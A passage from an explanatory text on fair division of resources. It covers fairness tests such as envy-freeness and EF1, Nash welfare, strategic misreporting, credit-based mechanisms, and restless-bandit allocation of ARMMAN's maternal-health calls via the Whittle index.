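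Harsanyi's reply fits an allocator well, because none of its recipients owned the hours or the phone calls beforehand, but it doesn't remove the complaint. Farah can accept that nobody used her and still ask why Dina's larger gains should determine her share. Maximin is open to the same objection. Moving from the utilitarian split to the maximin one gives Farah 2.21 more, while Dina loses 5.79 and Emil 0.79, so Dina could fairly ask why Farah's position should determine her share. Every welfare function weighs one person's loss against another's gain at some rate, and these rules differ only in the rate. Anyone who objects to this weighing because of the separateness of persons will want a guarantee that each recipient can check against her own share, such as that she would not prefer anybody else's.

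## Fairness tests applied to each recipient's share

Economists call a division *envy-free* if no recipient values another's share above their own. This is one of several tests of whether any individual recipient has grounds to object. A division that maximizes a welfare function can still fail these tests.

Suppose a charity's allocator has a washing machine, a cooker and a kettle to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana values them at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben at 5, 4 and 1. Their values are *additive*, so a set of items is worth the sum of the items' values. If Ana gets the washing machine and Ben gets the rest, their utilities are 6 and 5. If the kettle goes to Ana instead, they are 7 and 4. Both divisions total 11, the highest possible sum, so a utilitarian allocator could pick either.

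In the first division, Ben values his own share and Ana's at 5 each, so he does not envy her. In the second, he values his share at 4 and Ana's at 6, so he envies her, and he also gets less than half of the 10 points that all three items are worth to him. Nash welfare is higher in the first division, at 30 compared with 28.

### Four tests

The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) defines the main tests. Here vᵢ(S) is recipient i's value for a set of goods S, Aᵢ is the share i receives, M is the set of all goods and n is the number of recipients.

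- *Envy-freeness*: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i and j.
- *Proportionality*: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every i.
- *Equitability*: vᵢ(Aᵢ) = vⱼ(Aⱼ) for every pair i and j.
- *Maximin share*: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ MMSᵢ for every i, where MMSᵢ is the most that i could be sure of if she divided the goods into n bundles herself and then received the worst one.

A person's maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into bundles and choosing last. This extends the old method where one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. Ben would put the washing machine in one bundle and the other two items in another, so his maximin share is 5. The second division gives him only 4. The maximin share is a personal benchmark, unlike the maximin rule, which compares different people's utilities.

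If the allocator hands out everything and values are additive, an envy-free division is also proportional, because a share that is at least as good as each of the n shares is at least as good as their average. With three or more recipients, a proportional division may not be envy-free. In one of the survey's examples, a recipient values her own share at 10 out of a total of 30, exactly a third, but values another recipient's pair of goods at 12.

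Equitability is the only one of the four tests that compares one recipient's utility with another's. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* that multiplying one recipient's values by a constant preserves envy-freeness but can destroy equitability. Equitability, like the utilitarian rule, therefore needs utilities on a common scale. It is also hard to satisfy exactly, and no division of Ana and Ben's three items achieves it.

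### What to ask for when goods are indivisible

If the allocator had only a washing machine to give, either Ana or Ben would get nothing, and that person's share would fail both envy-freeness and proportionality. Having more goods than people doesn't always help, since five identical, indivisible goods can't be split equally among three people who want them. A lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand, but someone still ends up with less.

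Researchers therefore use weaker tests that forgive a gap of one good:

- *Envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1): for every i and j, either Aⱼ is empty or vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for some good g in Aⱼ.
- *Proportionality up to one good* (PROP1): for every i, vᵢ(Aᵢ plus g) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some good g outside Aᵢ.

The removal or addition is hypothetical, so nobody's share changes. EF1 is the stronger test, but an allocator can achieve it by letting recipients take turns picking their favourite remaining good. Someone who picks before you in every round may do better than you overall. But if you ignore their first pick, you pick first in each round, so you don't envy the rest of their share.

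If Ana picks first, she takes the washing machine, Ben takes the cooker and Ana gets the kettle. This is the division Ben objected to, but it passes EF1 because Ana's share without the washing machine is worth only 1 to him. EF1 offers weak protection whenever one item is worth much more than the others.

A stricter test, *envy-freeness up to any good* (EFX), requires that removing any single good from the envied share eliminate the envy. The allocation fails EFX because Ben values Ana's share without the kettle at 5 and his own at 4. Nobody knows whether the allocator can always satisfy EFX for four or more recipients with additive values. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a counterexample with three recipients and eight goods, but its values are not additive. For additive values, the algorithm in *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) ensures that each recipient's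 share is worth at least 64.77% of what EFX would require.

It is also sometimes impossible to give every recipient their maximin share. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) uses an example with four recipients and eleven goods to show that no method can guarantee everyone more than 20/21 of their maximin share. The algorithm in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (2025) always gives everyone at least 7/9.

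The weaker tests don't help decide who should get ARMMAN's live calls, because every choice passes them. If no mother gets more than one call in a week, ignoring that call leaves nothing to envy, so EF1 holds whichever 1,000 mothers the allocator chooses. Every mother's maximin share is zero, because most of the 200,000 bundles would be empty, so any choice meets it. PROP1 also holds, since adding one call would give any mother far more than a 200,000th of the total. The original tests fail for every choice. These tests can separate good divisions from bad ones only when recipients get several goods each, for instance if the operator counts calls over many months.

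### Why maximising Nash welfare gives EF1

The website Spliddit divides goods among people after each person distributes 1,000 points across the goods to show how much they value each one. In January 2016, a user who was dividing more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture with his three brothers tried the site's demonstration with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone. The site gave one person three goods and the other two one each, and he wrote in to ask why.

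Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, explain why Spliddit gave one person three goods and the other two one each. The site applied the strongest fairness test it could satisfy, then maximised the sum of the recipients' values. Envy-freeness and proportionality were impossible, so it used the maximin share, which was one good each. Every division of the goods gave the same sum of 1,000 points, so maximising it did not favour a more even split. Nash welfare, the product of the recipients' values, does favour one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit switched to it that May.

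The switch rests on a theorem that Caragiannis and colleagues proved. If values are additive, every division that maximises Nash welfare is EF1 and also *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Efficiency follows at once, since any such improvement would raise the product. The argument for EF1 supposes that a Nash-maximising division leaves i envying j by more than one good, and derives a contradiction:

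1. Among the goods in j's share that i values, take the good g with the lowest vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g). This is the good that costs j least for each unit that i gains.
2. Because g is the best bargain in the share, it makes up no larger a fraction of the share's value for j than for i: vⱼ(g)/vⱼ(Aⱼ) ≤ vᵢ(g)/vᵢ(Aⱼ).
3. Since i would envy j even without g, vᵢ(Aⱼ) is greater than vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g). Losing g therefore costs j a fraction of less than vᵢ(g)/(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)).
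4. Moving g to i multiplies i's utility by (vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g))/vᵢ(Aᵢ) and j's by more than the inverse of that. The product goes up, so the division did not maximise it after all.

If some recipient must get nothing, the rule first gives positive utility to as many recipients as possible, then maximises the product of their utilities. The theorem still holds, but it does not specify which recipients should get positive utility.

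Taking turns also gives EF1, but it can waste value. Suppose Ana values four items at 4, 3, 3 and 3, while Ben values them at 10, 1, 1 and 1. If Ana picks first, she takes the first item and one other, for a utility of 7, and Ben gets the remaining two, for a utility of 2. Both would gain if she swapped her first item for his two, giving her 9 and him 10. Maximising Nash welfare produces that division.

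Maximizing the sum of utilities and the maximin rule can both fail EF1 (envy-freeness up to one item). Suppose six identical items are each worth 1 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Maximizing the sum gives all six to Ben. Maximin gives Ana five and Ben one, so each has a utility of 5. Maximizing Nash welfare gives them three each. With 600 items, maximin would give Ana 500 and Ben 100, and Ben would have to ignore 400 of Ana's items to stop envying her.

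*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that, for any fixed k, maximising Nash welfare is the only welfare-maximising rule that always gives envy-freeness up to k goods. The same is true of proportionality up to k goods. The theorem covers welfare functions that are continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive, and cases where everyone can get something of value. It depends on allowing utilities on any scale. When utilities are whole numbers, maximum harmonic welfare also guarantees envy-freeness up to one good (EF1).

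Finding the Nash-maximising division is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, but Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a program for Spliddit's point system that handles 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. In 1,281 real Spliddit divisions, the Nash solution gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time and never gave anyone less than three-quarters of it, although the worst-case guarantee for three people is only half. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, give an algorithm that quickly finds an EF1 and Pareto-efficient division without computing the Nash solution, as long as the values are not too large. *The Cost of EFX* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding such a division for additive values in general.

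How much EF1 can reduce the total value depends on the number of recipients. According to Amanatidis and colleagues, two recipients always have an EF1 division with at least 86.6% of the highest possible total value, if each recipient's values for all the items add up to the same amount. With n recipients, the highest possible total value can exceed the best EF1 total by a factor that grows like √n.

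A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires additive values, so it doesn't cover resources with diminishing returns, such as hours of physiotherapy. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (2026) describes such a case with two recipients and eight goods. Every EF1 division gives each recipient four goods, but for each of these divisions there is another that would make both recipients better off, so an operator has to give up either EF1 or efficiency.

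### When EF1 and equitability conflict

Equitability also has a one-good version, *equitability up to one good* (EQ1), which requires vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vⱼ(Aⱼ without g) for some good g in Aⱼ. It compares i's utility with j's own utility, not with i's valuation of j's share. When values are additive, an allocator can always satisfy either EF1 or EQ1 on its own. In *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) ran experiments on real preference data and found that approximate versions of envy-freeness and equitability were often achievable together, along with Pareto efficiency.

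Hosseini and colleagues prove that EF1 and EQ1 cannot always be satisfied together. In a trivial case, one person values each of four goods at 1 and the other values them all at 0. EF1 requires giving the first person at least two goods, which violates EQ1 because the second person's utility is always 0. To rule out such cases, they require everyone's values to add up to the same total. They also study the simplest preferences, where a recipient either wants a good (value 1) or doesn't (value 0), and the allocator must hand out every good.

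Under these conditions a division that is both EF1 and EQ1 always exists for up to seven recipients. But Hosseini and colleagues construct an instance with 113 recipients and 341 goods, in which each recipient wants exactly 165 goods, that has no such division. The proof works by counting:

1. Of the recipients, 83 want the same 165 goods. Giving each of them two would take 166, so at least one gets no more than one good that she wants.
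2. EQ1 then limits everybody to two wanted goods.
3. For any four goods, at least one recipient wants all four. If a share contained four goods, that recipient could not be its owner, who may have only two wanted goods. She would value the share at 3 or more after ignoring one good, while having at most 2 herself, which breaks EF1. No share can therefore contain more than three goods.
4. The 113 shares can hold at most 339 goods, which leaves two over.

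The overlap in step 3 comes from labelling goods and tastes with strings of five binary digits, excluding the string of all zeros. A recipient wants a good if the good's string and the recipient's taste string both have a 1 in an even number of positions. Wanting four given goods places four conditions on a taste's five digits, so at least one non-zero taste always meets all four.

A lottery can't avoid the result, because every possible outcome fails at least one of the two tests. However, the counting argument no longer holds if the allocator may withhold two goods. It is unknown whether a smaller counterexample exists for groups of 8 to 112. The preferences are also highly artificial, and Freeman and colleagues' experiments suggest that operators can often satisfy both tests approximately.

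### Goods that arrive one at a time

So far the allocator has seen all the goods before dividing them. In *online* fair division, it has to assign each good on arrival, as a food bank does with donations or a scheduler does when sharing spare processors among research teams. If everyone values the goods identically, the allocator can preserve EF1 after every arrival by giving each new good to whoever has the least valuable share. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) also includes a proof that no deterministic rule can do this when values differ.

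Randomising helps more with proportionality than with envy. Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026), in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, assume that arrivals do not react to the allocator's choices. Giving each good to a random recipient is proportional on average, but the same person can be unlucky repeatedly. Their rule instead favours people who have received little relative to their share. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives everyone an approximation to PROP1 that worsens in proportion to log log(n/δ), which grows extremely slowly. For EF1, every randomised rule has some sequence of goods on which its chance of achieving even a rough approximation is exponentially small in n.

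Fair allocation is even harder when each recipient can hold only a limited amount. Cohen, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints*, study an allocator that must immediately and irrevocably give each good to a recipient with room for it or put it in a pool of unallocated goods. Recipients may envy goods in the pool as well as each other's, but only sets of goods that would fit within their own capacity.

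They prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of this kind of envy-freeness, even if recipients ignore any fixed number of goods. This holds even when there are only two recipients with equal capacities and identical values, all goods are the same size, and the allocator knows how many will arrive.

A small case of their proof shows why. Two recipients each have room for five parcels, and 90 parcels arrive in six batches of 15. Each parcel in the first batch is worth 1, and the value per parcel rises sixfold with each new batch. The recipients can hold ten parcels between them, so at least five from every batch end up in the pool.

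Suppose a recipient takes nothing from one batch, and every later parcel is almost worthless. Her share is worth less than a single parcel from that batch, but the pool contains five that she had room for. Even ignoring one, the other four are worth more than her share, so EF1 fails. To prevent this, each recipient must take at least one parcel from each of the six batches, but each has room for only five. Because the rule is deterministic, anyone who knows it can work out in advance which batch it will skip and choose the sequence accordingly. The theorem doesn't cover randomised rules.

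The difficulty comes from not knowing the goods in advance. *Computing EF1 Allocations under Budget Constraints in Polynomial Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds an EF1 division for any capacities and additive values when the allocator sees all the goods beforehand. But checking whether a given division is EF1 is computationally hard in this setting, so a recipient may not be able to verify the guarantee herself.

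Cohen and colleagues' proof also relies on values that grow without limit. If recipients agree on what goods are worth, and the best good is worth at most Γ times as much per unit of capacity as the worst, the allocator can secure at least 1/Γ of the EF1 guarantee. It does this by giving each good to whoever has the least valuable share among those with room for it. Forecasts can also help, but they must predict how many goods of each combination of size and value will arrive, because separate forecasts of sizes and values aren't enough. A correct forecast lets the allocator do as well as if it had seen all the goods in advance. Forecast errors add at most as much envy as the total value of the miscounted goods.

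All these results assume that each recipient's value for a good is known by the time the allocator decides. Spliddit's users state their values, but ARMMAN's allocator has to estimate how much a call would help each mother. A division that passes every fairness test on the estimates may fail one on the true values.

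## How the agent learns what each recipient would gain

To maximise an aggregate objective, an allocator needs an estimate of each recipient's utility, which is how much they would gain from a given share. It can ask people what a share is worth to them, observe their choices, look at their past use, or predict what a share would do for them.

Asking recipients is the most direct method. On Spliddit, for example, users assign points to the specific items being divided. But they know what the points are for, and may adjust them to get more.

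People find it easier to choose between two items than to put a number on what each is worth to them. Most can say whether they would rather have a cooker or a washing machine, but few could say that the cooker is worth 80% as much. A single choice shows only which item a person prefers. Repeated choices give some idea of how strong the preference is, since a person who picks the cooker nine times in ten probably cares more than one who picks it six times in ten. But if a person picks the same item every time, the agent can't tell from those choices whether the preference is mild or strong.

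An agent can learn from recipients' past use without any extra effort on their part. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) lists clicks, skips, ratings and purchases as evidence of what people prefer. But use depends on supply, so a research group that could not get processors last year may look like one that did not need them.

Predictions are necessary when recipients can't know how much they would gain. ARMMAN's software, for example, estimates the effect of live calls from records. Predictions are also harder for recipients to manipulate. But they estimate an outcome that the operator picked, such as staying enrolled, which may not be what the recipient cares about most.

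### Comparing one person's units with another's

Even perfect information about each person separately would not put everyone on one scale. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List (2002) partly agrees in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, arguing that observable evidence always fits several rival scales, but that we can still choose between them for good reasons. We can do so by treating certain states as equally important for everyone or by fixing a link between utility and something observable. ARMMAN's objective makes such a choice by counting staying in the programme equally for every mother.

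List distinguishes several kinds of comparison, and the welfare functions require different ones. The utilitarian rule requires comparing gains, such as whether Ana would gain more from a cooker than Ben, regardless of who was better off to begin with. Maximin requires comparing levels of welfare to find out who is worst off, but not the size of gains. Nash welfare requires neither comparison, only a meaningful zero point on each person's welfare scale.

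Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable when one common unit can measure them all. They show that several well-known rules amount to adding up utilities in different units. For lotteries over prizes, one unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. Summing utilities in that unit is equivalent to rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range and adding them up. If the unit is instead a fixed percentage increase in the chance of every prize better than the worst, the sum becomes Nash welfare. An operator who picks one of these rules therefore implicitly picks a unit for comparing users' utilities.

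A common shortcut is to make everyone's values add up to the same total, as Spliddit does. This assumes that the whole set of goods matters equally to everyone. In the previous section's example, Ana values a washing machine, a cooker and a kettle at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben values them at 5, 4 and 1. Suppose Ana's flat is empty and Ben's is furnished, so that on a true common scale her values are 60, 30 and 10 while his stay the same. The utilitarian rule would then give her everything. Making the totals equal turns her values back into 6, 3 and 1, so the rule gives Ben the cooker.

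The result also depends on which other items are on the list. If the charity adds a bicycle that is worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ana, his normalised values for the original items halve, to 2.5, 2 and 0.5. The cooker now goes to Ana, although neither has changed their mind about it.

Another version sets each person's favourite outcome to 1 and their least favourite to 0. List reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman thought this was justified if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, but doubted that utilitarians should add up utility in this sense. Normalising is still often the best an operator can do, and it at least stops anyone from gaining by writing bigger numbers.

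### How recipients can mislead the allocator

Without normalisation, recipients can easily cheat the utilitarian rule. Ben can multiply his values by ten, claim 50, 40 and 10, and get all three items.

A fixed total of 10 points prevents that trick but not others. If Ben knows Ana's values, he can claim 6.5 for the washing machine, 3.5 for the cooker and nothing for the kettle. He then narrowly outbids her for the two big items and leaves her the kettle. Those two items are really worth 9 to him, whereas he would have got 4 or 5 by reporting honestly.

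Under Nash welfare, which ignores scale, multiplying all his values by ten achieves nothing. But Ben can still misstate how the items compare. Honest reports give Ana the washing machine and him the other two items. Suppose he claims 7, 0 and 3 instead:

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Product with Ben's false values |
|---|---|---|
| Cooker | Washing machine, kettle | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Cooker, kettle | Washing machine | 4 × 7 = 28 |
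| Washing machine, cooker | Kettle | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| Washing machine | Cooker, kettle | 6 × 3 = 18 |

The remaining divisions score 7 or less, so Ben gets the washing machine and the kettle. His share is worth 6 to him instead of 5, and Ana's drops from 6 to 3. Because Ben pretended not to want the cooker, giving it to Ana appeared to sacrifice the least value.

This lie is risky, though. If Ana's values were 7, 2 and 1, the same false report would leave Ben with only the kettle, while an honest report would still have given him 5. Under Nash welfare, cheating depends on knowing the other recipients well, which is more likely among three brothers than among thousands of strangers.

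### Charging a price

Economists' usual remedy is to make people pay for what they claim. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three laboratories value a night on a shared microscope at £10, £7 and £4. If each bids its true value, the first wins and pays £7, for a net gain of £3.

The winning laboratory could not have done better by lying. A bid of £8 or £20 would have won at the same price of £7, and a bid of £6 would have lost. The second laboratory could have won by bidding £11, but it would have paid £10 for something worth £7 to it. A laboratory's own bid determines only whether it wins, and the others' bids set the price, so it can never do better than by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid.

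Money has a drawback for an allocator that serves a population, because a bid reflects what people can afford as well as what they need. Caradonna and Raines give an example with two possible taxes and three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others. When they add up losses in money, the richest household's proportional losses count up to three times as much as another household's, and the total loss is lower under the tax that falls mainly on goods the richest household buys less of. The other tax is better when they add up losses in their common unit instead.

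Cash can be unsuitable even when wealth is not a concern. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) mentions computing capacity, laboratory equipment and services within an organisation as cases where a cash market may be inappropriate or awkward to run.

### Artificial credits

An allocator that serves the same people repeatedly can charge them in credits instead. In the scheme Csóka studies, each participant starts with a budget of credits, which in the simplest case is the same for everyone. In every round, participants bid for a single item, up to what they have left. The highest bidder gets the item and pays their bid, and nobody else pays. Credits are worth nothing after the last round, so the only reason to save them is to win a later round. A laboratory that bids high for a night it barely needs will have less to spend when it has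 an urgent sample.

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) cites food banks in the United States, which use a system of this kind to divide donated food. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) covers several items at once. Buyers divide their credits among the items, and the credits placed on each item set the odds in a lottery for it.

Csóka proves that a participant who bids well can secure a minimum, the "fair floor", over a long series of rounds. With n participants and equal budgets, the floor per round is

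(1/n) × the expected highest of n independent draws from her own values

A recipient's floor is what she would get if everyone's needs varied as hers do and the item always went to whoever valued it most. Suppose ten laboratories share a microscope, and one of them needs it only for urgent samples, which it has on one night in ten. A fixed rota would cover 10% of its urgent nights, while the floor is equivalent to covering 65% of them.

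The 1.283 in Csóka's title follows in three steps:

1. Each participant can secure her floor even if all the others collude against her. The winner pays exactly the winning bid, so a group of rivals can do no more harm than one rival holding all their credits.
2. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, everyone must get at least her floor, since otherwise she would switch to the strategy that secures it.
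3. No possible allocation gives every participant more than 1.283 times her floor. This step comes from Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, and improves on a factor of about 1.58 that follows from earlier work.

In the long run, no other way of allocating the item could make every participant more than 28.3% better off than she is in equilibrium. Some alternative might still help one participant far more than that while hurting another. The guarantee holds whatever units each person's utility is in, so it can't limit how much an alternative could raise the sum of utilities. It also assumes that needs in one round are independent of needs in the next, which isn't true for a laboratory with a month-long deadline.

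Credits show when a recipient's need is high compared with her own usual need, but not how it compares with other recipients' needs. If one laboratory's samples are always vital and another's are always trivial, equal budgets guarantee both laboratories the same fraction of the nights. The operator can give the first a bigger budget, but that requires the comparison between recipients that credits were meant to avoid. Credits also don't help ARMMAN if each mother can get at most one live call, because she has nothing to save credits for.

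### Credit fairness for users who lend

Sometimes the recipients own the resource. Several departments might pool their computers in a cluster so that each can use the others' machines when its own are not enough. The allocator then has to decide what a department can claim later if it lends machines now.

*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) starts from a standard rule that treats each round separately and maximises the lowest utility relative to contribution. Users report how much they need, and capacity beyond that is worth nothing to them. The rule is efficient, nobody gains by lying, and nobody does worse than they would by keeping their own machines. But it doesn't take earlier rounds into account. In the example below, three departments each contribute one unit per round, and each needs six units over three rounds.

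| Department | Need in each round | Gets without memory | Gets with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Biology | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Linguistics | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3 |

Under a rule without memory, Linguistics lends its unit twice and gets nothing back, so it ends with 1 unit while the others have 4 each. The last column shows Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, which records a credit for each unit lent and a debt for each unit borrowed. By the third round Linguistics has two credits, so it can claim 3 units, and everyone ends with 3.

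Their definition of *credit fairness* requires a ledger that meets five conditions:

- Lenders never lose credits or gain more than they lent, and borrowers never gain credits or lose more than they borrowed.
- If the other users together consume more than they contributed, the lender earns at least that difference in credits.
- The total number of credits never grows.
- A user who is not in debt can always have its own contribution back, and a user in debt can have its contribution minus the debt.
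- Nobody gets more than their contribution plus their credits while someone who needs more gets less than theirs.

When users earn credits for giving up resources, they can sometimes gain by lying. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats users alike regardless of who they are can be credit fair, efficient and proof against lying all at once. In their five-round example, a user needs one unit in the first round but reports needing none. It gives up that unit and earns a credit, which gets it an extra half unit in the second round and an extra unit in the fifth, for a total of 4.5 instead of 4. Unlike Ben, who exaggerated what he wanted most, this user gains by understating its need. Under LendRecoup, however, a user can't gain from a lie within the same round.

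Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 users over 500 rounds, with demands taken from records of a Google computing cluster. Under LendRecoup and the rule without memory, no user did worse than it would have with its own machines. Under two rules that favour whoever has received least so far, about 36% of users did worse, though the worst-hit lost only about 4% on average. But under those two rules, the worst-off user got about 40% as much as the best-off, relative to contributions, compared with 26% under LendRecoup and 8% under the rule without memory. Zahedi and Freeman treated the recorded demands as honest, so the simulation doesn't show how much lying would matter in practice.

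### Learning several people's preferences from comparisons

Sometimes the allocator makes one decision for everybody, such as what music to play in a shared office, and nobody can bid for a separate share. Ahmed and Ghasemi study an agent that learns what people like in such cases by repeatedly offering two options and asking each user which is better. Researchers call this a *dueling bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, the agent learns by trying options, and here it learns only from comparisons between pairs of them.

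Ahmed and Ghasemi assume that every user has a favourite that beats each other option more than half the time. User d's score for option i is

s_d(i) = 2 × the probability that d prefers i to her favourite

An option's score for a user is twice the probability that she picks it over her favourite. If she picks jazz over her favourite, folk, 30% of the time, jazz scores 0.6. Folk scores 1, because each of two identical options has a 50% chance of being picked. The agent then chooses how often to play each option so as to maximise Nash welfare, the product of the users' average scores.

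Learning these scores is costly. To find out how much a user likes jazz compared with folk, the agent has to play folk, which everybody else may hate, and a single zero wipes out the product. Ahmed and Ghasemi measure the cost as *regret*, the gap between the best possible product and the one the agent achieves, added up over T rounds. With K options and D users, they prove that every algorithm has some case where its regret is at least of the order of

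T^(2/3) × min(K, D)^(1/3)

For a single user, regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T. With many users, the paper's two algorithms come within logarithmic factors of the slowest possible growth in T. Ignoring those factors, the average regret per round falls tenfold when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. One algorithm finds each user's favourite option, then tests the other options against those favourites, and finally sticks with the best mix. The other keeps testing occasionally, so it can recover from bad early estimates.

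In simulations with ten users and ten options, the first algorithm gave the worst-off user about 50% more utility than an agent that maximised the sum did, while the average user got 3% less. An agent that chose a random user's favourite option each time did slightly better for the worst-off user, but its average was 12% below the sum-maximising agent's. Ahmed and Ghasemi also tested their algorithms on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with the people grouped by taste into five or ten "users". Their algorithms had the lowest regret in both cases.

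Like all choice data, the scores don't measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who always prefers folk, but only mildly, gives jazz a zero, just as someone who can't bear jazz does. The model also depends on honest answers. An office worker who understood the objective could claim to hate everything but folk, and the agent would have to play more folk.

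## Choosing whom to help each week: restless bandits and the SAHELI programme

Every week, ARMMAN has to choose which mothers get live calls, so ranking them once by predicted benefit isn't enough. Mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them, and a call made now affects who will need one later. The charity's software, SAHELI (Hindi for a female friend), handles this with a *restless bandit*, a model that Peter Whittle introduced in 1988.

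The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, so researchers call each option an *arm*. In a restless bandit problem, every arm keeps changing even when nobody pulls it, unlike in an ordinary bandit problem. For ARMMAN, each arm is a mother, and pulling it means ringing her.

### Two states, two actions and K calls

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe how SAHELI fits this model:

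- *States.* Each week a mother is either engaging or not engaging. She is engaging if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, which is about half the average message.
- *Actions.* A health worker either rings her that week or doesn't.
- *Transition probabilities.* These are her chances of engaging next week. There are four of them, because the chance depends on her current state and on whether she gets a call.
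- *Reward.* A mother counts as 1 in each week that she engages and 0 in each week that she doesn't. Later weeks count for slightly less.
- *Budget.* Health workers can ring at most K mothers a week.

The allocator maximises the expected total reward from all mothers, which is the utilitarian rule applied over time. The budget makes this hard, because the best choice for one mother depends on the states of all the others. Without it, the allocator could easily plan for each mother separately. In its first trial, SAHELI served a group of 7,668 mothers. Each mother has two possible states, so there are 2^7,668 possible combinations, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects to find an efficient method that always solves it exactly.

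### The Whittle index

Whittle's solution was to swap the budget for a payment. Xiong and colleagues set out the derivation, which has five steps:

1. Relax the budget, so that the allocator may make K calls a week on average instead of at most K in every week.
2. Remove the budget and pay the allocator a subsidy, λ, for each mother it leaves alone. It now maximises the long-run average of Σₙ [rₙ + λ(1 − aₙ)], where rₙ is mother n's reward and aₙ is 1 if she gets a call and 0 if not. The higher λ is, the fewer calls are worth making.
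3. Split the problem up. Nothing links the mothers any more, so the sum separates into N small problems with two states each.
4. For each mother, find the λ at which calling and not calling are equally good. This is her *Whittle index* in her current state.
5. Bring back the budget by ringing the K mothers with the highest indices each week.

The two-state model is small enough to work out by hand. Take a mother who is not engaging this week. Let p be her chance of engaging next week without a call and p′ her chance with one. V(E) is the total future reward, including subsidies, that the allocator can expect from her if she starts a week engaging, and V(N) is the same total if she starts it not engaging. The discount factor β makes each week count for a little less than the one before. The two actions are then worth:

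not calling: λ + β[p V(E) + (1 − p) V(N)]

calling: β[p′ V(E) + (1 − p′) V(N)]

They are equal when

λ = β(p′ − p)(V(E) − V(N))

Her index is therefore the rise in her chance of engaging, multiplied by what engaging is worth in the long run and discounted by a week. To find that long-run worth, let q be the chance that an engaging mother is still engaging a week later without a call, and assume that calls make no difference to mothers who are already engaging. An engaging mother is worth 1 more this week, and next week her chance of engaging is higher by q − p. The gap V(E) − V(N) must then equal 1 + β(q − p) times itself, which gives

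index = β(p′ − p) / (1 − β(q − p))

The allocator can compute each mother's index separately, then rank the mothers by index. In the first trial, SAHELI grouped mothers into 40 types, so it needed only 80 indices, one for each type in each of the two states.

The ranking is still an approximation, because the budget in step 5 is stricter than the one in step 1. Under certain conditions, the ranking approaches the best possible policy as the number of mothers grows and the fraction who can get a call stays fixed. Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, warn that these conditions are hard to verify and that the result may not carry over to populations of realistic size.

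The derivation also assumes that the allocator can call the same mother again, but ARMMAN's mothers get at most one live call. Xiong and colleagues simulated 200 patients using breathing machines for sleep apnoea, with an allocator that could help ten patients in each of ten rounds and nobody more than once. The Whittle index achieved only 46% of the best possible reward, because it helped patients who would have gained more from help later. Xiong and colleagues' own index allows for waiting, and its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as the population grows.

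### Why the ranking follows benefit and not need

Suppose Lata, Meena and Nisha have all stopped listening this week, and there is time for one call. In the table, β is 0.9 and q is 0.8 for all three.

| Mother | Chance of engaging next week, no call | Chance with a call | Rise | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lata | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Meena | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Nisha | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

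Meena gets the call although Nisha is worst off, just as Bina got the call ahead of Chitra in the first section's example. Nisha would overtake Meena only if a call raised Nisha's chance of engaging to about 0.26.

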